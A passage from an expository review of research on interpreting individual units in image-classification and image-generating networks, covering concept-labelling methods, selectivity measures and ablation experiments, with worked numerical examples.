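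Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of matched concepts. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the number considerably, although the network classified scenes slightly better with it (50.5% against 50.0%). Across the networks compared, however, those with more kinds of object detector tended to provide better features for classifying a new set of images. Widening the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts. Random mixtures of a layer's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, which suggests that single units are special in this respect.

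Zhou and colleagues also followed units while they retrained an object classifier on scenes. In the fifth layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their label and 117 changed it. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 changes, 96 were between concepts with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 were between similar types of object. This makes labels like "white dog" look less secure, because the unit may have been responding to a white, streaky texture that dogs happened to have.

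### Object units in the 2020 study

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They loosened the threshold from 0.5% to 1% and replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation program. Because the program outlines objects automatically, they could use any images. The list of concepts grew to 1,825.

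The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with an IoU of at least 0.04. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts, so the shift from parts to objects continues up to the last convolutional layer. Several units match the same concept in some cases, such as "airplane" and "head", so we can't tell from the total of 93 concepts how many of the 512 units reached the threshold.

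Bau and colleagues' main example is unit 150, which responds to airplanes. The training labels include airfields, runways and hangars but not airplanes, and pictures of these places don't always contain one. The unit's IoU with airplanes is 0.09. They then tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of single-object pictures, by classifying a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplanes it recognised and the share of other objects it rejected, was 85.6%. So a unit can outline a concept badly and still be a fairly good sign that the concept is somewhere in the picture. But balanced accuracy gives airplanes half the weight, even though they are only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and it doesn't show how many of the pictures above the threshold are airplanes.

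The segmentation program also makes errors. Its average IoU with human labels is 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. A unit that outlined objects perfectly would score only about 0.23 on average against the program's outlines. A score of 0.09 for airplanes is therefore better than it looks, but mistakes that a unit shares with the program could also raise its score.

The same study also found object units in a network that generates pictures of kitchens and was trained without labels. In one of its middle layers, the researchers counted 19 units specific to objects and 41 that match parts of objects. One unit predicts fairly well whether a generated picture will contain a large window (78.2%), but the network often draws large windows without activating it, so other units must also be able to produce them.

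### Combining concepts into formulas

Network Dissection gives each unit only one label by design, but a unit labelled "dog" may well respond to other things too. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the thresholds and the IoU but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit, for example, gets the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the search builds them up gradually. It starts with the ten best single concepts for a unit, extends each with every one of the 1,105 concepts in the list, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length. With three ways of joining two concepts, each round involves about 33,000 candidates. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) puts an exhaustive search in the same setting at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations,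 and notes that the gradual search may miss the best formula.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was to be expected, because a higher limit still permits all the shorter formulas, so the best score cannot fall. Even 0.099 is low, since two regions of equal size with that IoU share only 18% of each region's area. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the units' behaviour remains unexplained.

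The formulas are more useful for exposing bad labels. Unit 106 was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, enough to count as a detector under the original rule. A three-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raised it to 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to many kinds of sports grounds, and "bullring" was only the best-matching single label available.

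The two researchers inspected a random sample of 128 units to see how often a formula describes one coherent thing. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts in the formula.

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | kinds of tower, or things found in bathrooms |
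| Unrelated words with a common appearance | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", read as vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | water that is not blue |

The result depends heavily on the 28 units in the middle row, without which the meaningful share falls from 69% to 47%. An observer has to notice, for example, that cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, and someone who missed this might have called the unit polysemantic. If we count these units as meaningful, we should accept that some units have a clear subject for which Broden has no label.

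### Looking below the strongest activations

Formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, such as five ranges from weak to strong, and search for the best formula for each range. A unit thus gets one label per range.

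Their preliminary experiments indicated that the network uses several ranges of activation to reach its decisions, and that weak and strong activations tend to get different categories of label. A layer may look uninterpretable in its strongest activations but be interpretable in its weaker ones, or the reverse. Any count of detectors, including those above, therefore depends on the range of activations the researchers examined.

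La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially, and they recommend reporting other measures alongside it. Two of these separate selectivity and coverage, which the IoU combines. "Activation coverage" is the share of the unit's active region that lies on the concept, which indicates selectivity. "Detection accuracy" is the share of the concept's area that the unit marks, which indicates coverage. In the three-image example, they are 8/16 = 50% and 8/32 = 25%, respectively.

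### Labels from a larger vocabulary

*CoSy* (2024), a work on evaluating verbal descriptions of units, points out that Network Dissection and the formulas both depend on images with outlined concepts. Such images are expensive to make, so the vocabulary of concepts stays small. Two methods from 2022 avoid this limit by using networks that connect images and language.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the method takes the images that activate a unit most, uses CLIP to compare them with about 20,000 common English words, and picks the word that matches best. It doesn't require anyone to outline objects in the images. Its labels include "graduating" and "nursery", which are more specific than those of the older methods.

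MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, produces a phrase instead of a word. As Lee and colleagues explain, it looks for the description d that maximises

$$\log P(d\mid E)-\log P(d)$$

where E is the set of image regions that activate the unit most. The first term is high for phrases that fit the regions, and the second subtracts an amount for phrases that are common anyway. Suppose "a room" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 in general, while "table lamps" has 0.02 and 0.0001. "A room" fits better in absolute terms, but it is only twice as likely as usual, and "table lamps" is 200 times as likely, so MILAN would choose "table lamps".

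The subtraction doesn't always work. In the comparison published with *CLIP-Dissect*, MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. Network Dissection did well on colours and textures but failed on concepts missing from its list. The comparison is weak evidence about which method is best, because it used a handful of examples and came from the developers of a competing method. The developers also reported, against their own interest, that not every unit corresponded to a clear concept.

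A vocabulary of 20,000 words is more likely to include the right word for a unit, but it is also more likely to include a wrong word that happens to suit the top images. Both methods also go back to using only the strongest activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the formulas and the outlines, but has a model draw the outlines instead of people. A user can add or remove concepts after seeing the first results, and the method redraws only the outlines affected by the change. The quality of the labels therefore depends on the quality of the model's outlines, as in the 2020 study.

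### Units that respond to an absence

All these methods assume that something in the image makes the unit active. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves that a network can also contain units that encode the absence of a concept. Such a unit needs a negative weight on an earlier unit that responds to the concept, and some other source of positive input to activate it when the concept is missing. For example, if g is the activation of a grass unit and s that of a sheep unit, a later unit could compute

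$$z=\max(0,\;g-2s)$$

The unit outputs 1 for grass alone. It outputs 0 for grass with sheep, because 1 − 2 is negative, and also for a picture with neither. So the unit is active for grass without sheep. Its top images would all show grass, and anyone asked for the common theme would answer "grass", since people don't normally list what a picture lacks.

A formula such as "grass AND NOT sheep" wouldn't help much here, because the formulas work pixel by pixel and a pixel that shows grass hardly ever also shows a sheep. The region for "grass AND NOT sheep" is therefore almost identical to the region for "grass", even in a picture full of sheep. To detect the absence of sheep, the method would have to check whether there is a sheep anywhere in the unit's patch of the image.

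The proof shows that such units can exist but doesn't show that they are common. But one requires only a negative weight and a positive input, and trained networks have many of both. Any label based on what is visible in the top images could therefore miss much of what the unit does.

### Testing whether the labels are accurate

Since each method returns a label for every unit, the labels need a test of their own. One approach is to make new images of the labelled concept and see whether the unit responds. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does this with a program that generates images from text. It produces a set of images for every candidate label and averages the unit's activation over each set. If a(k) is the average for label k, the label's score is

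$$\phi(k)=\frac{a(k)-\min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t)-\min_t a(t)}$$

where t runs over all the candidate labels. Suppose the averages run from 0.5 for the weakest label to 4.5 for the strongest, and "lamp" has 3.5. Its score is 3/4 = 0.75. The test has a real advantage over asking raters about top images, because the label has to predict the response to images that played no part in choosing it.

But the score is relative to the unit's own range. If a unit's averages run only from 1.00 to 1.04, the label with 1.04 still scores a perfect 1, although the unit barely distinguishes it from the others. Like the labelling, the test therefore always produces a best match, even when the match is weak. Reporting the range next to the score would help.

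In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought many existing tests into a single mathematical framework. They ran two simple checks on the tests, making massive changes to the concept labels to see whether the score changed. Many commonly used measures failed these checks.

The share of a unit's active photographs that contain a lamp can't distinguish a unit that responds to most lamps from one that responds to only a few. In the earlier example, a unit is active on 20 photographs, 18 of which contain a lamp, in a collection with 100 photographs of lamps. It scores 90% on this measure, and would still score 90% if the label "lamp" were deleted from the 82 lamp photographs on which it is inactive. The IoU, counted in photographs, would rise from 18/102 (0.18) to 18/20 (0.90). Asking raters about a unit's top images has the same limitation as measuring the share.

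Human ratings can cover all of a unit's activity, not only its top images, but this takes many more ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that such a study would have cost $108,000, and describes ways of choosing images and combining ratings that cut the cost to $720. The study compared five of the best methods for describing units in image networks. Linear Explanations, which describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, did best by a sizeable margin.

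The most accurate descriptions came from a method that lets a unit have several concepts to different degrees, which counts against the claim that each unit has its own concept. But the comparison only ranks five methods, and the best of them may still describe many units badly.

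## Testing "object detectors" as detectors

A good object detector should respond to most images of its object and not to other images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) held units in image classifiers to this standard in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Several groups had reported units highly selective for objects, but they had measured selectivity in different ways and drawn conflicting conclusions. Gale and colleagues therefore applied many of these measures to the same units.

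### The units and the images

Most of the work concerns AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes input from the entire previous layer and outputs a single number per image. The last layer has one unit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training pushes those units to be detectors. Gale and colleagues asked whether units in the hidden layers, which have no assigned class, become detectors too. They tested 233 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 2,738 of the 4,096 in the sixth and 2,239 of the 4,096 in the seventh.

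They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, an average of about 722 per class. Excluding the rest probably makes the test easier for the units, because it removes pictures too unclear for the network to recognise. It also makes each miss more informative, because if a unit does not respond to a lamp that the network classified correctly, the network must have recognised the lamp by other means.

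Gale and colleagues also examined a few units from two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, trained on either objects or scenes. They chose units that Network Dissection had already labelled as object detectors.

### What each measure rewards

Precision is the share of the images above some activation threshold that belong to the class. Zhou and colleagues used a version of it, asking workers to name the theme of a unit's top 60 images, and one of their lamp units had a precision of 0.84. Gale and colleagues approximated this measure by finding the most common class among each unit's top 60 images. A unit can have high precision if it responds most strongly to one class, even if it misses many members of that class. With about 722 images per class, the top 60 can include at most about 8% of an average class.

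Two standard measures from signal detection fill this gap. The hit rate is the share of images in the class that activate the unit above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Suppose a class has 1,300 images in a collection of 1.3 million, and 90 of them are among the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. The unit's precision is 90% at that threshold, but its hit rate is only about 7%. A lower threshold would include more images from the class, but also more from outside it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the same unit.

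| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the class above it | 90 | 1,040 |
| Other images above it | 10 | 64,935 |
| Precision | 90% | 1.6% |
| Hit rate | 6.9% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0008% | 5% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.07 | 0.75 |

The last row is called informedness. Gale and colleagues calculated it for every class at every threshold and kept each unit's highest value. But informedness can be high even when most of the images above the threshold show something else, as happens at the loose threshold here. The other images outnumber the class by almost a thousand to one, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

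Localist selectivity is the strictest measure. A unit is localist for a class if every image of the class activates it more than any image from another class does. One odd photograph is enough to disqualify a unit, so Gale and colleagues added a graded version, the share of the class that ranks above the first image from any other class. If a unit's 26 strongest responses came from one class of 1,300 images and the 27th did not, the unit would score 2% for that class. Another version allows up to 5% of the images above an activation threshold to come from other classes.

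Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues had used in their work on ablation, compares average activations instead:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

The first mean is the unit's average activation over the images of class A, and the second is the average over all other images. Gale and colleagues chose the class with the highest mean as A. For a unit whose activations are never negative, the score runs from 0, when the two means are equal, to 1, when the unit responds only to images of class A.

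A unit that rarely fires can still score close to 1. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for 13 of the 1,300 images in the class and for 130 of the 1,298,700 others, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activations are 0.1 and 0.001, so the score is 0.099/0.101 = 0.98. Yet the unit misses 99% of the class, and ten of every eleven images that activate it come from other classes.

The last measure was how people interpreted synthesised images. For units in AlexNet's fifth, sixth and eighth layers, Gale and colleagues used a separate network to generate 100 images that strongly activate each unit. In earlier work with such images, one made for a fifth-layer unit looked like a lighthouse. A unit can score well on this measure if its synthesised images are recognisable, even if other kinds of images also activate it.

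### The verdict on hidden units

The measures gave quite different estimates of how selective the units were, and Gale and colleagues judged precision and the mean-activity score misleadingly high. When used to classify objects, even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both, as did the chosen units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Gale and colleagues concluded that deep convolutional networks for image classification do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

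This is strong evidence about the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, because the tests covered more than 5,000 units and most of each layer. The conclusion about convolutional networks in general goes further than the evidence. Gale and colleagues looked at only a few units in the other two networks. These were promising candidates, but a rare unit elsewhere could still pass.

Later work supports their criticism of the measures. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and in the other, they added the label to as many random images as already had it. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. The score based on top images did not fall for any unit after they added false labels. The plain difference between the two means, which is closely related to the mean-activity score, fell for only about 60% of units after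 they deleted true labels. Intersection over union passed both tests.

By the same standard, informedness is flawed. It is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy. When Oikarinen and colleagues used units to predict concepts and deleted half the labels, balanced accuracy fell for only 64% of units. For a rare concept, the images that lost their labels become false alarms, but too few to change the false-alarm rate noticeably. This flaw makes units look better than they are, so it can't explain why Gale and colleagues found no detectors.

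The choice of measure also matters for simpler questions, such as how many units respond to faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they counted each position in a channel separately, they classed up to 20% as face-selective using an index that requires roughly twice as strong a response to faces as to other things, but at most 3% using the other three measures. When they counted whole filters, a different measure gave the highest figure, up to 35%. A percentage of "selective units" therefore means little without the measure and the cut-off.

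### An earlier test with fewer classes

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik tested single filters in the fifth layer of a network with AlexNet's design six years before Gale and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014). They looked for filters that fire strongly for every member of a class, such as cats, and for nothing else.

The test used images of cut-out objects from 20 classes and scored units by average precision, which takes both misses and false alarms into account. When a unit is scored as a cat detector, all the images are ranked by the unit's activation, precision is calculated at each cat in the ranking, and the results are averaged. If the ranking is cat, dog, cat and there are no other cats, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

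Agrawal and colleagues found filters that came close to this ideal for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision dropped significantly even at modest hit rates. They also trained classifiers on growing sets of filters to see how many were needed to reach 90% of the performance of all 256. In the network trained only on ImageNet, this took 15 filters for people and 100 each for cows and sofas.

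Single filters did somewhat better in this test than in the later one, probably because the test was easier. With only 20 classes and the background removed, there were fewer things to mistake for a cat. The classes were also broader. ImageNet has separate classes for several breeds of cat, so a filter that responded to every cat would produce false alarms when tested as a detector for any one breed. In Agrawal and colleagues' test, the same filter would be a nearly perfect cat detector.

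### Grandmother cells in recurrent networks

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Bowers and colleagues reported units of this kind in recurrent networks that model human short-term memory. Many of these units were localist for a particular letter or word. For example, one responded more strongly to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it. Gale and colleagues found no units anywhere near as selective in the image classifiers.

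The difference may come from the task. The recurrent networks had to hold several words at once, and *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) argues that distributed codes are often unsuitable for this because they blend. In the earlier code with one unit for colour and one for shape, a red square is (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, −1), which add up to (0, 0). A red circle and a blue square also add up to (0, 0), so the network can't tell which pair it is holding. With one unit per object, the pairs are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are easy to tell apart. Psychologists call this blending the superposition catastrophe. It is different from the superposition in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

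Bowers and colleagues found localist units when they trained the network to recall a series of words, but not when they trained it on letters or words one at a time. An image classifier also processes one picture at a time and gives it one label, so a separate unit for each object is less necessary.

These units show that training can produce units that meet even the localist standard. Matching them is harder for units in image classifiers, though, because photographs of lamps vary much more than the spelling of a word. Their failure to do so is therefore weaker evidence against object detectors than their low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

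### Useful evidence without detection

A unit that fails as a detector may still carry some information for the network. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. A unit that responded to 71.2% of airplanes and nothing else would have this balanced accuracy, and so would one that responded to 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of everything else.

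In the second case, the unit would be a poor detector. Among 100,000 pictures spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, 200 would show airplanes. The unit would respond to 171 of them and to 14,371 other pictures, so only 1.2% of the pictures that activated it would be airplanes. That is still about six times the 0.2% in the whole collection. If four units of this quality all responded to a picture and their errors were independent, the chance of an airplane would rise to about 71%. Units in the same layer probably share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, later layers can combine many weak signals, so a network can recognise airplanes reliably even if no single unit can.

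Gale and colleagues' test also differs from Network Dissection in that it scores whole images rather than regions. A unit could be good at marking where a lamp is in some pictures and still miss lamps in many others. This is a fair defence of Network Dissection, but it doesn't justify the name "detector", because a unit needs so little overlap with the labelled regions to be called one.

A harder problem for Gale and colleagues is that their tests on AlexNet used only ImageNet's classes. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) shows that some fifth-layer filters are specific to one part and detect it well in several kinds of object. A perfect wheel detector would respond to nearly every ambulance, but also to buses, tractors and bicycles. Scored as an ambulance detector, it would have a high hit rate but far too many false alarms, much like the invented unit at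 its loose threshold. The AlexNet results are therefore evidence against units for whole object classes, but they provide much less evidence about units for parts, textures or broader groups.

These tests are consistent with the claim that a hidden unit's strongest responses come mainly from one kind of thing. They contradict the stronger claim that the unit's activation alone shows whether a picture contains a given object, at least for the units examined. If a unit called "lamp" is near its maximum, there is probably a lamp in the picture, but there may also be one when the unit is silent.

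## Removing units to see what the network loses

A unit's selectivity doesn't show whether the network relies on it, so researchers also use ablation, in which they hold the unit's output constant and measure how much worse the trained network performs. In a convolutional layer, they hold the unit's whole channel constant so that it carries no information about any part of the image.

To remove a unit, researchers fix its activation at some value, usually zero. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that using the unit's average activation instead did more damage in convolutional networks. A unit's measured importance therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

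### What a single removal can hide

Suppose units A and B each output 1 when a picture contains a lamp and 0 when it doesn't. A later unit adds the two outputs and labels the picture "lamp" if the sum reaches a threshold. The table shows the labels for a picture that contains a lamp.

| | A + B | Answer with threshold 1 | Answer with threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units working | 2 | lamp | lamp |
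| A removed | 1 | lamp | no lamp |
| B removed | 1 | lamp | no lamp |
| Both removed | 0 | no lamp | no lamp |

With a threshold of 1, the network needs at least one of A and B to recognise lamps, but removing only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. With a threshold of 2, removing either unit destroys the ability completely, so each seems to be responsible for all of it. Yet A and B respond to lamps in exactly the same way in both networks. The results differ because ablation measures what a unit contributes given everything else that remains, which depends on the rest of the network as much as on the unit.

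The sentiment unit is an example of such redundancy, since Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier did almost as well without it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out another limit of ablation in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. During training, all the other units are adjusted with the removed unit present. Ablation therefore shows how a finished network performs after suddenly losing a unit, but not whether the network would have done just as well if it had never developed such a unit.

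### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network's most selective units are also its most important. They examined a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity with the mean-activity score that Gale and colleagues later criticised, then set that unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased.

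They compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it, using Spearman's correlation, which uses only rankings. The correlation is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by damage, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. In the digit network it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had minimal impact. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm than removing unselective ones. Selective units were also no more important than the rest in the ImageNet network.

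Part of the −0.428 correlation may come from ranking all the layers together. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth and that removing units does more damage in early layers. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When they calculated the correlation for each layer separately, they found that the early layers accounted for nearly all of it and that the later layers showed no relationship. The result for the later layers is more relevant here, because researchers have found most object units there.

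The selectivity score could explain some of the result, but not all of it. The score can be high for units that rarely fire, and removing such a unit can affect only a few images. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they used mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about an image's class and can also be high for units that are informative about several classes.

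They also found that networks that generalise better rely less on individual units. Networks trained on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst.

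Morcos and colleagues concluded that it may be misleading to study a network through its most selective units or through the inputs that excite a unit most. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as textures or parts, so they couldn't say whether the conclusion extends to such features.

### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy can change little even when accuracy on a few classes falls sharply. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore reports accuracy for every class after removing units one at a time. The experiments used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, with one version of each trained on ImageNet and another on images of 365 kinds of scene.

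One unit in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes responds to beds. Removing it lowers overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and also lowers accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

Both observations can be true because every class has the same number of test images, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even if a network stopped recognising a class, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 points, provided the other classes stayed the same. Removing a unit that matters a great deal for only one or two classes therefore barely changes overall accuracy.

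This reconciles the two studies well for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but less well for CIFAR-10, which has ten. In CIFAR-10, a loss of 23 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, and Morcos and colleagues would probably have noticed if removing selective units regularly caused such losses. Redundancy is a more likely explanation for CIFAR-10, since the last three layers of their network each had 512 units to distinguish ten classes.

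Large losses in single classes were common in Zhou and colleagues' networks. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer of the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst of 365 classes will always show some loss by chance, but with 200 test images per class, 10 points is a net loss of 20 images, which is hard to attribute to luck. Some classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, though these had no apparent connection to what the unit responded to.

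Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions to check that units are special in this respect. They rotated the layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated the result back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did. So the information that particular classes depend on is more concentrated in units than in random mixtures of them. Some carefully chosen mixture might matter even more, so the comparison doesn't show that units are the best directions to look at.

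#### Whether a unit's selectivity or label predicts the damage

In these networks, removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues describe selectivity as a good predictor of this damage, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, call the correlation relatively weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Barrett and Morcos were reviewing a challenge to their own earlier work, but their description seems fairer, because a correlation of that size leaves about 95% of the variation in the ranking unexplained. Barrett and colleagues also note that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, whereas many were unimportant.

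Zhou and colleagues had more success predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on the units of two others with the same design. Using each unit's overlap with the concepts in Network Dissection, the classifier named the correct class for 198 of 512 units (38.67%). With 365 possible classes, this is good evidence that the labels are related to what units do for the network. The classifier was still wrong for most units, however, so a label doesn't establish a unit's causal role. Two other measures, including class selectivity, gave almost the same accuracy.

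How much a class depends on single units also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half the channels in the fifth layer at each training step. This discourages the network from relying on any one of those channels. Removing single units from the trained network did much less damage than in one trained without dropout. Fewer units matched a concept, and accuracy was about two points lower.

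### Removing a few units, or all but a few

Removing A and B together eliminates the redundancy in that example. Zhou and colleagues did this for groups of units by repeatedly removing the unit whose absence most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over the classes, accuracy fell by 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

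In a 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's recognition of a given scene in the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

The researchers measured how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, using balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. They also recorded ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes, on which random guessing scores 0.27%.

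| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the losses look smaller than they are. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises about 28% after losing four units and about 7% after losing twenty.

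The result was similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, and removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network gets most of its accuracy for each class from a small number of units.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The network needs those few units, and removing them barely affects overall accuracy, so the damage is specific to the class. The claim that 20 units are nearly sufficient is weaker. A network could reach 77.7% by recognising 90% of ski resorts while also mistaking about 35% of all other scenes for ski resorts. Such a network would still be responding to something typical of ski resorts, but it would produce too many false positives to be useful for finding them.

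These experiments also don't show that any one unit stands for ski resorts. With 365 classes and 512 units, the lists of each class's four most important units have 1,460 places, so an average unit appears on nearly three lists. Units that appeared on more lists tended to match a labelled concept better, as one would expect if the units represent things like snow and trees, which are useful for recognising many kinds of scene.

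Adversarial attacks gave further evidence of the link between units and scene classes. Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but the network classified it as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that removal had shown to be important for the true class and the false one.

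### Switching units off and on in an image generator

Researchers can see what a picture-generating network loses when they remove units, whereas with a classifier they can only infer it from wrong answers. Bau and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of the outside of a church. They worked with an early layer of 512 units, where the picture is still an 8×8 grid, and looked for units whose active regions matched the trees in the finished pictures.

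Zeroing the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new picture showed walls and windows. The pictures looked about as realistic as before.

This is a better test of the labels than the ski resort experiment, in which the researchers chose units because removing them did damage and looked at the labels afterwards. Here they chose the units by label alone, and the label correctly predicted what would disappear. But almost half of the tree pixels remained, so units outside the 20 must also help to draw trees.

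The researchers also added doors by forcing 20 door units to a high activation at a chosen position. On a building, this produced a door whose size and style suited its surroundings, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. It produced almost no doors in the sky or on trees. "Door unit" is a reasonable name for what these units contribute, but whether a door appears also depends on the rest of the network. Radford and colleagues had steered generated text with a single sentiment unit, whereas the interventions on trees and doors took sets of 20 units.

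### Training networks to have fewer selective units

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the limits of ablation by changing how much selectivity a network develops in the first place. Training normally minimises the network's classification error. They added a second term that depends on how selective the units are:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and ŷ is the network's predicted probability for class c. The first term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term contains μ, the class selectivity averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The loss penalises selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing the average to 0.22 lowers this penalty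 by 0.13.

The table shows the effect of penalising selectivity. Each setting used 20 networks, trained from different random starting weights. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
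| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its top class as to the others on average. The ratio is 1.6 at a selectivity of 0.22 and 1.3 at 0.12. So the first network performed slightly better when its units were less selective, and no worse than it originally did when they were barely selective.

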